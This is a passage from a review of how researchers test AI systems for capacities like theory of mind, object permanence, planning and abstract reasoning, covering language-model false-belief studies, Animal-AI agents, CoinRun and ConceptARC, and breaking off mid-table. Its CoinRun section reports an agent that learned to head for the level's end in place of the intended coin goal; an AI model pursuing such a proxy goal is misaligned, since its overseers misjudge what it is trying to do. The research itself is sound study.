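Kosinski revised the stories during 2023 in response to criticism and added true-belief controls, some much like Ullman's alterations. The popcorn task now had three controls, in which Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. The false-belief story and its controls each had a second version with the contents and the label swapped. The model answered two questions about each of the eight stories, one about what was really in the container and one about the person's belief, and had to get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that always repeated the label would pass the false-belief story but fail when Sam looked inside or heard the truth.

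The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the older models solved none. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds in past studies, but those children had taken different tests. The all-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences between models. If mistakes were independent, a model would need about 98% accuracy on each question to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%.

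In the story with the cousin's phone call, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 had given "chocolate" a 97% probability in Ullman's similar story. GPT-4 was probably better at this, but the order of events also differed. In Kosinski's version Sam hears the truth after reading the label, while in Ullman's she reads the label last, and Ullman had noticed that a label read at the end of a story strongly affected the answer. This seems to have affected GPT-4 a little too, since it answered correctly 88.5% of the time when Sam looked inside the bag and then read the label.

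Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcome the controls but ask for more. They want researchers to rule out explanations such as associative learning and build a case from several kinds of evidence, as scientists who study animals do.

### Why transparent containers caused trouble

GPT-4 did much worse when the container was transparent. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested altered stories systematically, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container items right. Guessing between the two foods would score 50%, so the models were consistently following the label. Shapira and colleagues, like Ullman, took such failures to mean that the models relied on superficial patterns.

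A model could also fail because it missed some step between "transparent" and "she knows what is inside". Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by writing the missing steps into the story one at a time. In a typical item, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version from each model.

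| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
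| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Telling GPT-4 that people can see into transparent containers made no difference, which suggests that it did not fail because it lacked this knowledge. Telling it that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but only telling it that she recognised the contents helped a lot. The last two rows show controls for the effect of adding any extra sentence or any mention of Anna's mind. Both controls helped, but much less.

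GPT-4 was much better at reasoning from Anna's knowledge than at inferring it, so its failure does not show that it was unable to use what a character knows. Once the story said that Anna recognised the contents, GPT-4 usually ignored the misleading label, even though the new wording was no closer to familiar test items than the old one. But Pi and colleagues point out that working out what someone knows from what they see is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and with the new wording the model no longer has to do this.

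The altered stories are also harder for people than Ullman assumed. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. Pi and colleagues note that people did fairly badly on the transparent container especially, possibly because Anna's delight comes straight after she reads the word "jam", so a reader may assume that the label caused it. Since people with a theory of mind also fail this item, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

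### A cautious answer and a lucky one

Strachan and colleagues used those alterations in a side experiment, part of a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people. The models and the people scored near the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 also did at least as well as people at understanding irony, hints and stories about misdirection, but it did worse than people on the faux pas test.

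In one of its stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not make this clear. This is strictly true, but it counts as an error because people readily conclude that Lisa did not know.

Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question of this kind correctly. It could work out the likely explanation but had not committed to it in its original answers, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models to avoid unsupported statements. Scoring those answers as failures to understand Lisa's state of mind would have understated GPT-4's abilities.

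LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one of its sessions, but the expected answer in that test is always that the speaker did not know. The researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker's remark suggested knowledge, ignorance or neither. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the stories that suggested knowledge from the neutral ones, so its high score probably reflected a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know.

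### Can language statistics explain human answers?

The argument had shifted by 2025, when *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a review Ullman co-wrote, concluded from the published successes that language models can pass tasks designed to evaluate theory of mind in people. But most of those successes came from a few commercial models whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Trott and colleagues instead tested 41 models that anyone can download, using 12 stories like the one about the wine.

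Each story had 16 versions, which varied whether David watched the wine being moved, whether the last sentence was "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the", and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is correct only if David was away. The human answers came from 613 people, who each completed one passage.

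In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% correct and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether exposure to language alone could account for how people answer. They used each model's log odds to predict the human answers, then added whether the character had watched. This addition improved the prediction for all 41 models, which means the log odds did not capture everything that influenced people. What these models had learned from text therefore could not fully account for the human answers.

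This result leaves open whether text could be enough. The comparison left out the strongest commercial models, and a better model might learn more from the same kind of training. The models also had to pick a word without reasoning first. Phrasing the task as a question raised the instruction-trained models' average only from 59% to 62%.

People did resemble the models in one respect, as both were more inclined to name the first location after "thinks" than after "looks for", regardless of what the character had seen. Saying that John *thinks* something often suggests that he is wrong, and a model could learn this from ordinary text. The same pattern appears in Ullman's results for the cat, where GPT-3.5 was more likely to give the wrong answer after "thinks" in all four stories.

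This habit could make a weak test very misleading. Suppose that a model always names the first location after "thinks" and the second after "looks for", without using what David saw:

| Last sentence | David was away | David watched |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | Right | Wrong |
| "David looks for the wine in the" | Wrong | Right |

The model would score 50% on the full set, no better than guessing, but 100% on a test that contained only false-belief stories ending with "thinks".

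### Belief tracking during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same stories to copies of models saved at different points in training and found that improvement required both a large model and a large amount of training text. Pythia models, which trained on at most about a tenth as much text as Olmo2 models, stayed at chance at every size. Among the Olmo2 models, only those with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training.

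Olmo2 13B generally learned to report the facts of a story (where the object started, where it ended up, and who moved it) before it did well on the false-belief questions. That order makes sense if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events.

Other results are hard to reconcile with a coherent understanding of the story. When the researchers asked about the character who had moved the object (Marta, in the story about the wine), Olmo2 13B tended to choose the old location if the sentence used "thinks", even though that character knew where the object was. The model leaned further towards the old location if the other character had been away, as though it had confused the two characters' beliefs. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat in 2023.

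Olmo2 13B was also bad at identifying who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the person who moved it later. Working out who has a false belief requires knowing who did what. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds. Further training after the main stage made Olmo2 13B much better at false-belief stories without "thinks", but did not remove its problems with that word.

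### Where a model separates belief from reality

Test answers alone can't show whether a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for that separation inside open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

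As a model processes a text, it computes many internal numbers at each token. Steele and colleagues found small components of this internal state that they could copy from the model's state on one text to its state on another, leaving the rest unchanged. If copying a component changes the model's answer in a predictable way, that is good evidence that the component carries the relevant information.

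One component, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, stores the colour. Copying its contents from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup makes the model answer "red". This storage is not specific to beliefs, because a component that the researchers had identified from questions about beliefs had 87–95% as much effect on questions about reality.

A second component, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. The researchers copied it from a text about a belief into a question about another text, which the model would otherwise have answered with the real colour. The model then gave the colour that the character in the second text believed, and never the colour from the first. The component had changed which perspective the model answered from, but had not carried over a colour. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct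 answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing other components of the same size had almost no effect.

The researchers also used stories in which the model had to infer a character's belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. They always mentioned two colours and varied the order of events, so the model could not succeed by repeating the only colour or the last one.

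This is strong evidence that these models do more than match a story to a familiar answer. Their ability may still be narrower than theory of mind, since the texts were short and formulaic and the models did not have to predict what anyone would do. A companion paper reports that the same kind of mechanism handles fiction, hypothetical situations and different times. A general ability to separate what is true in different contexts helps with tracking beliefs, but it need not include the ability to work out what a person would notice or remember.

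Steele and colleagues also found both kinds of error when they asked models what one character thinks another believes. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 9% right, but 100% when the prompt led it through the reasoning, so the low score understated its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 88% right on stories about a cup's colour, but only 57% to 65% on stories about an object's location, where its answers depended mostly on the order in which the story mentioned the places. A test that used only the colour stories would have overstated its ability.

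### Predicting an opponent

In a false-belief story, a model answers questions about other people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead made models act on their expectations of an opponent. They compared 251 people with 2,099 model runs collected between August and October 2025.

In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by anticipating the employer, a program that adapts to the employee's play over 150 rounds. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

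| Player | Average points per round | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time and seemed unable to anticipate the employer. One extra instruction raised its score to the human level. Gemini's score also rose, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance, so a higher score does not always mean better predictions.

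The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 scored above the human average against every program, and did better as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse.

Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of strategy to the choices. In the employee game, the model that best fit both people and GPT-5 was one in which players consider how their own choices will affect the opponent's. This fit does not establish how GPT-5 made its choices, and the model underestimated how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking (43% of rounds in the simulation, 53% in the actual games). The opponents were programs that followed rules, so a player who spotted regularities in their moves could do well without attributing beliefs to anyone.

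### Altered stories and current models

The experiments on models' internals and those with altered stories are easier to reconcile than the early dispute suggested. Both fit a system that can represent a belief separately from the facts but is unreliable at working out what that belief should be. Steele and colleagues' stories state who saw what, and even fairly small models used that information. In Pi and colleagues' stories, GPT-4 had to infer that Anna would recognise what she saw, and it usually failed to do so.

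It is less clear whether that still describes the best models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the stories about Anna, Ben and Carol, but those stories don't test the inference that GPT-4 missed. GPT-5's results come from games. The 20% score with transparent containers came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and neither Steele and colleagues nor Sohail and colleagues repeated that test on newer models.

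Giving current models the old altered stories would be inconclusive, because the stories have been online since 2023 and the models may have been trained on them. Ullman expected this problem and apologised in a footnote to future researchers for probably making their work harder. A better test would use new alterations, give them to people as well, and include versions that state the steps a reader would otherwise have to infer, so that researchers could trace a failure to a particular inference.

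## How have reinforcement-learning agents been misjudged?

A language model taking a false-belief test only has to read a story and answer, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to act, often for hundreds of steps. If a reward rolls behind one of three walls in a simulated room, the agent has to notice it, treat it as still existing, remember where it went and steer around the obstacles before time runs out. The score doesn't show which of these the agent failed to do.

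A passed test is also ambiguous evidence of a capacity, because training strengthens whatever actions led to reward. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of a reward that rolls left behind a screen. An agent that doesn't understand object permanence could still find it if training had happened to reward going forward a few steps and then turning left.

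Researchers who study animals face the same ambiguity, but as Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Animal-AI Environment*, they can assume that an animal can already move around, recognises shapes and colours, and wants the food. A trained agent may not be able to push a box or walk around a wall unless its training included boxes and walls.

### The Animal-AI environment

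Beyret and colleagues built Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena with realistic physics, so that researchers could give agents versions of animal experiments. The agent is a sphere that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It receives a picture of what is in front of it and a reading of its own speed. Green and yellow spheres serve as food, and touching a red zone ends the attempt. The agent also loses a little reward at every step. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, and can "turn off the lights" by sending the agent a black picture.

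Entrants in the 2019 Animal-AI competition knew what objects the arena could contain but had not seen the 300 test tasks. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) later compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34%. Children and agents did about equally well at fetching food in an open arena and choosing between visible rewards. The children did better on the other eight categories of tasks, and the gap on object permanence was one of the largest.

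Some of the agents' successes also looked fragile. The competition winner, Trrrrr, got around a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but did very badly when it started inside and the food was at the point. Its developers had given it extra reward during training for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps. It still failed two ramp tasks that the runner-up passed, but an observer could easily mistake its attraction to ramps for an understanding that ramps lead to food.

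The game made extra demands on the children as well. Their results were related to how often they played joystick-controlled games, but not clearly to their age. They also had twice as long as the agents to finish each task.

### Rewards that go out of sight

Voudouris and several of the same researchers then introduced a much larger set of object-permanence tasks in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). One task adapts a test for primates in which an experimenter hides food under one of three cups. The agent cannot move at first and watches a reward drop behind one of three walls. It then has to choose a ramp to the space behind one of the walls. Once there, it can't get back out, so it can't search each place in turn. In the control version the walls are transparent or missing, but the agent still has to climb the right ramp.

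An agent could pass the three-cup task by going to where it last saw the reward. Another task, adapted from an experiment on day-old chicks, makes that rule unreliable. A reward rolls away from the agent, the lights go out, and when they come back on the reward is behind a wall on the left or right. The agent has to work out where the reward is from the reward's earlier path or from which wall could hide it. Going behind the largest wall often works here, but it doesn't help with the three cups. An agent that passes both tasks is therefore unlikely to be relying on either rule alone. In a third task, the reward drops into one of up to 12 holes in the floor.

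In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Voudouris, Liu and colleagues gave all three tasks to 30 children aged 4 to 7 and to agents trained with either PPO or Dreamer-v3. PPO adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will change. They trained five agents with each method, on different selections of tasks. They also wrote an agent by hand that approaches any reward it can see, avoids red zones and goes around walls. This agent does not remember rewards it has seen, so it cannot have object permanence.

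The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these agents and the children passed. The first Dreamer agent had trained only on basic tasks, the second had also trained on the versions with visible rewards, and the third had trained on samples of both the visible and hidden versions.

| Subject | Basic tasks | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Holes, visible | Holes, hidden | Chick task, visible | Chick task, hidden |
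|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Dreamer, basic | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer, plus visible | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer, plus samples of both | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Hand-written rules | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

Scoring above chance on the hidden chick tasks is not evidence of object permanence, because the hand-written agent passed 49% of them without remembering anything. Two of the Dreamer agents passed 21% and 25%, far more than the 3% for random actions but less than the hand-written agent.

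The second Dreamer agent passed none of the hidden cup tasks, but it also passed only 1% of the visible ones, so it had some problem with the cups unrelated to hiding. Its failure on the task with the holes is more informative, because there it did as well as the children when it could see the reward (70%) and passed only 6% when it could not. Either it did not treat the hidden reward as still existing or it could not remember which hole to go to.

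The researchers conclude that only the children showed evidence of robust object permanence, and they limit this conclusion to the training and settings they used. The limit matters because some of the training went badly. The Dreamer agent with the longest and most varied training passed 10% of the basic tasks, compared with 80% for the one trained only on those tasks.

Simple rules also worked fairly well on the original competition tasks. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, an updated description of the arena, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) calculated where newer agents would have placed among 64 competitors. An agent with hand-written rules would have come 27th, and Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th, even though it had trained on a third of the test configurations.

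### Working backwards from results to abilities

Comparing visible and hidden versions by eye is hard when tasks differ in many ways at once. Burden and colleagues developed a statistical method for this called a measurement layout, which models how a subject's abilities and a task's demands combine to determine whether the subject passes.

The basic element is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The model subtracts the task's demand from the subject's ability and applies this function. If the two are equal, the probability of meeting the demand is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the ability exceeds the demand and falls towards zero as the demand exceeds the ability. For a simple task in which an agent has to see a reward and reach it, the core of the model is

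P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − visual demand)

where smaller rewards have a higher visual demand. The probabilities are multiplied because neither ability can make up for the other. An agent that moves perfectly but cannot see the reward will still fail. The full model also makes a reward behind the agent harder to reach, allows for a preference for turning left or right, and includes random noise.

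The method uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's abilities from the tasks' demands and the agent's results. It starts by treating a wide range of abilities as possible, then gives more weight to those that would have made the observed passes and fails likely. It can estimate each agent's abilities without other agents' results, whereas factor analysis needs results from a whole population of subjects.

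As an invented example, suppose an agent's ability to navigate and its ability to track hidden objects are each either weak (1) or strong (5), and all four combinations are equally likely at first. Reaching the reward places a demand of 3 on navigation. A hidden reward also places a demand of 3 on object tracking, while a visible one places none. The agent meets a demand of 3 with probability σ(2), or 88%, if the relevant ability is strong, and σ(−2), or 12%, if it is weak.

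| Navigation | Tracking | Chance of passing, visible | Chance of passing, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 88% | 78% |
| Strong | Weak | 88% | 10% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 10% |
| Weak | Weak | 12% | 1% |

If the agent fails one hidden task, the probability that its tracking is strong drops from 50% to 37%. What the failure means then depends on how the agent does on a visible task:

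| Results | Probability that tracking is strong |
|---|---|
| Failed one hidden task, passed one visible task | 25% |
| Failed one hidden task, failed one visible task | 46% |
| Failed five hidden tasks, passed five visible tasks | 0.1% |
| Failed five hidden tasks, failed five visible tasks | 38% |

If an agent can reach visible rewards, five failures on hidden-reward tasks are almost conclusive evidence that it doesn't track hidden rewards. Otherwise, the failures provide little evidence about tracking, because poor navigation already explains them.

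Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the 2019 competition, using 69 of its simpler tasks. It distinguished between some agents with similar scores. One agent that passed 36% of the tasks had an estimated navigation ability of 0.25 on a scale up to 5.3 and a visual ability of 1.07 on a scale up to 1.9. Another passed 39% with the opposite pattern, 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. These estimates were very uncertain, and nobody could check them directly because the agents' real abilities were unknown. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the method predicted results on individual held-back tasks better than the agent's overall pass rate did.

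### Fraudsters and Achilles heels

Burden and colleagues tested whether the method could recover abilities correctly by applying it to invented agents with known abilities. They split into two teams. Team A wrote rules for how likely each of 30 agents was to pass any given task, then used the rules to generate results on 2,188 tasks from the object-permanence battery. Team B received only the results and had to describe the agents.

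Five of the agents were reference cases, such as one that passed everything and one that passed half the tasks at random. Eleven "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but also had a particular weakness. One passed 95% of tasks without lava (the red zones) and 10% of tasks with it. Twelve "context-specific" agents did well on only some kinds of object-permanence task. The last two were "Fraudsters", which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward.

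Team B's model had seven abilities, including memory, vision, handling ramps and object permanence. Its descriptions were right in about 75% of cases, and it was especially good at finding the weaknesses of the Achilles heel agents. The agent that could not handle lava passed only 53% of the tasks. A researcher who saw only that total might have concluded that the agent had poor object permanence. Team B correctly concluded that it had object permanence and a problem with lava.

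The method credited both Fraudsters with object permanence, giving them the same estimate as the agent that passed every task. An agent can pass every task except some of the chick tasks by going to the last place the reward was visible, and only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that tested object permanence. The Fraudsters passed 99% and 94% of tasks overall. Adding more cup tasks would have strengthened the wrong conclusion. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

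Team B also underestimated some agents' abilities. One Achilles heel agent had object permanence but a poor memory, so it did worse when the reward stayed hidden for longer. Team B had assumed in its model that object permanence depends on memory, so these results lowered the estimates of both. Another agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green. Team B had not included colour in the model and attributed the failures to a slight problem with lava.

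The model could predict an agent's results well even when the description of its abilities was wrong. Burden and colleagues scored predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The model beat the overall pass rate for 21 of the 30 agents, tied for four and did worse for five, including both Fraudsters. One of its best scores, 0.012 compared with 0.250 for the overall pass rate, was for a context-specific agent that passed the cup tasks and failed the other object-permanence tasks. But Team B had concluded that this agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so attributing the failures to platforms produced accurate predictions even though platforms were not the cause.

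### When the memory decides the result

The agent with a poor memory was hypothetical, but real agents can have the same problem. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained agents with different types of memory on a hidden-object task. Each agent stood in a simulated room in front of three identical boxes. A different object jumped out of each box in turn and went back in. The lids closed, the agent had to turn away, and it was then told which object to find.

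Agents with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from step to step, could not learn even the shortest version. Agents with a TransformerXL memory, which attends to individual past moments, learned the short version but stayed close to chance when there was a 30-second delay after each object appeared. The researchers designed a memory that divides the past into chunks, uses brief summaries to pick out the relevant ones and then looks at those in detail. Agents with this memory learned both versions.

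A researcher who had tested only the first two designs might have concluded that reinforcement learning does not produce object permanence. But the successful agents differed mainly in how they stored and retrieved past experience, so the failures are better evidence of a limit on memory. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the agents on this very task, so the successful ones may have learned which box to go to in this room without learning anything about hidden objects elsewhere. Testing the same agents on the cup and chick tasks, without further training, would help show how far the ability extends.

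### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. A trained agent reliably reaches it and seems to be trying to get the coin. But going to the end of the level earns the same reward in these levels, so the reward doesn't favor learning one goal over the other.

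*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated the coin from the end of the level by putting the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. It could still run, jump and avoid enemies, so the change had not made it incompetent. An observer who thought it was trying to get the coin had misjudged its goal.

Even when the coin is moved, counting the coins an agent gets can wrongly suggest that it is looking for them, because an agent on its way to the end of a level will run into many by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%. According to the paper, it is plausible that the trained agent's small advantage came only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

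The agent's habit of going to the end of the level depended on the levels it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were placed. That small variation was enough to make "go to the end" a worse rule than "get the coin".

### Planning without a model of the world

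The opposite mistake is to deny an agent a capacity because its design has no component for it. Some agents plan with an explicit model of the world, a part of the program that predicts the results of possible actions. "Model-free" agents have no such part, but that alone does not show that they only react to their current input.

Sokoban is a good test of whether an agent plans. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Model-free agents can learn to solve these puzzles, but success alone does not show whether they plan or have learned many good reactions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside one such agent, whose network processes the board several times before each move.

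Researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal numbers for each square of the board. The classifiers could predict the direction from which the agent would later step onto the square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. So the network held information about the agent's future moves, and this information became more accurate as the network did more processing.

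The classifiers might have picked up information that the agent did not use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the internal numbers to represent a different route, and the agent tended to follow the new one. This is good evidence that the internal plan guided its behaviour, so the lack of an explicit world model is poor evidence that an agent cannot plan. The study covered one game and one type of network, and it does not show that model-free agents plan in general.

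### Rodent tests for language models

Tests for animals appeal to people worried about the tests in the earlier sections, because the subject does not have to describe itself and many of the tests are meant to distinguish understanding from learned associations. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic experiments on rats and mice into small text-based worlds for language models. The model sees a map or view made of typed characters and chooses whether to move forward, turn or stay. It receives general advice, such as to repeat what earns reward, but is not told the goal of the task.

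The overall scores are averages across the nine tasks:

| Subject | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimated) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

Models differed most on the radial arm maze, a test of working memory in which four of eight arms contain food and the animal should not go back to an arm it has already emptied. Claude Opus 4.7 passed every trial, while no open-weight model passed more than 10%. At least one language model can therefore keep track of where it has been.

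It is much less clear that Opus outperformed rodents. No rodent took these tests. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, which used other measures and followed several sessions of training, and describes them as order-of-magnitude reference points. The scoring also favored the models, because each model saw every task in three visual formats and only its best format counted. With ten trials per format, luck alone would raise the score of a model that succeeds 70% of the time in all three to about 82% on average. Bugaud reports that using only the standard format lowers the models' scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points, which would put Opus between 72% and 82%.

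Translating an experiment into text can also remove the need for the capacity it was meant to test. In the Morris water maze, a rat learns over repeated trials to use landmarks around the room to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. In the text version, a symbol on the map shows where the platform is, so a simple route-finding program with no spatial memory succeeded every time by going to the symbol. The text version of the star maze also marks the goal, which is hidden in the original. A model's success on either task is therefore weak evidence of spatial learning.

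A model's score also depends on how it interacts with the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 20% and 57% depending on settings such as how many past steps it could see and how many moves it had to choose at once. Bugaud concludes that the results describe a model together with its interface, rather than the model alone. Some of that range is probably noise, since three runs with the same default settings scored 31%, 46% and 47%.

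The shuttle box may understate what the strongest models can do. In this test, a signal warns the animal of an unpleasant event, which it can avoid by crossing to the other side of the box. A basic reinforcement-learning program with no language ability succeeded in 100% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL-32B in 95%, but most of the leading commercial models succeeded in only 10–40%. Models that mastered the radial arm maze can probably learn such a simple association. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models may be more cautious about acting before they understand the rewards, and so run out of time in the 50-step trials. If so, their scores should rise when they have longer to explore.

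## Does a capacity count if the system solves the task in a non-human way?

A system can pass a test without taking a shortcut and still use a method that no person would. Researchers then have to decide whether the success counts, because they built the test to detect the human version of the capacity. Asking the system to explain its answers is one way to find out how it got them.

### Grid puzzles with a stated rule

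In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule that produced the changes and apply it to a new grid.

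ConceptARC is an easier relative of ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. When a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of ARC puzzles, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether models with such scores were using the abstract concepts the puzzles are about.

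The study tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on). The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw images. The table shows the percentage of grids each solver got exactly right, with the models at medium reasoning effort. In two conditions, the models could also write and run Python programs.

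| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, but it would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, so its score partly reflects an auxiliary demand. The puzzles that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. Given text and Python, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles, compared with 61% for people, but only 47% of the puzzles about tidying up a messy pattern, compared with 89% for people.

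The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. These are the percentages among correct grids, with the models using text and Python:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Impossible to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
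| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Of the rest, 91% were intended. If all the missing and unclear rules had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, people would have done little better than o3.

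### Finding the middle colour

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. One person's rule began "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input", and o3 gave an equivalent rule. Claude's rule used the digits that stand for the colours. It was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them from smallest to largest, and choose the second, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on the order of the digits, which the designers meant to be arbitrary.

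Some invented rows show where the two rules agree and where they differ:

| Row of colours | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | Red | Red |
| Grey, grey, green, grey, grey | 5 5 3 5 5 | Green | Green |
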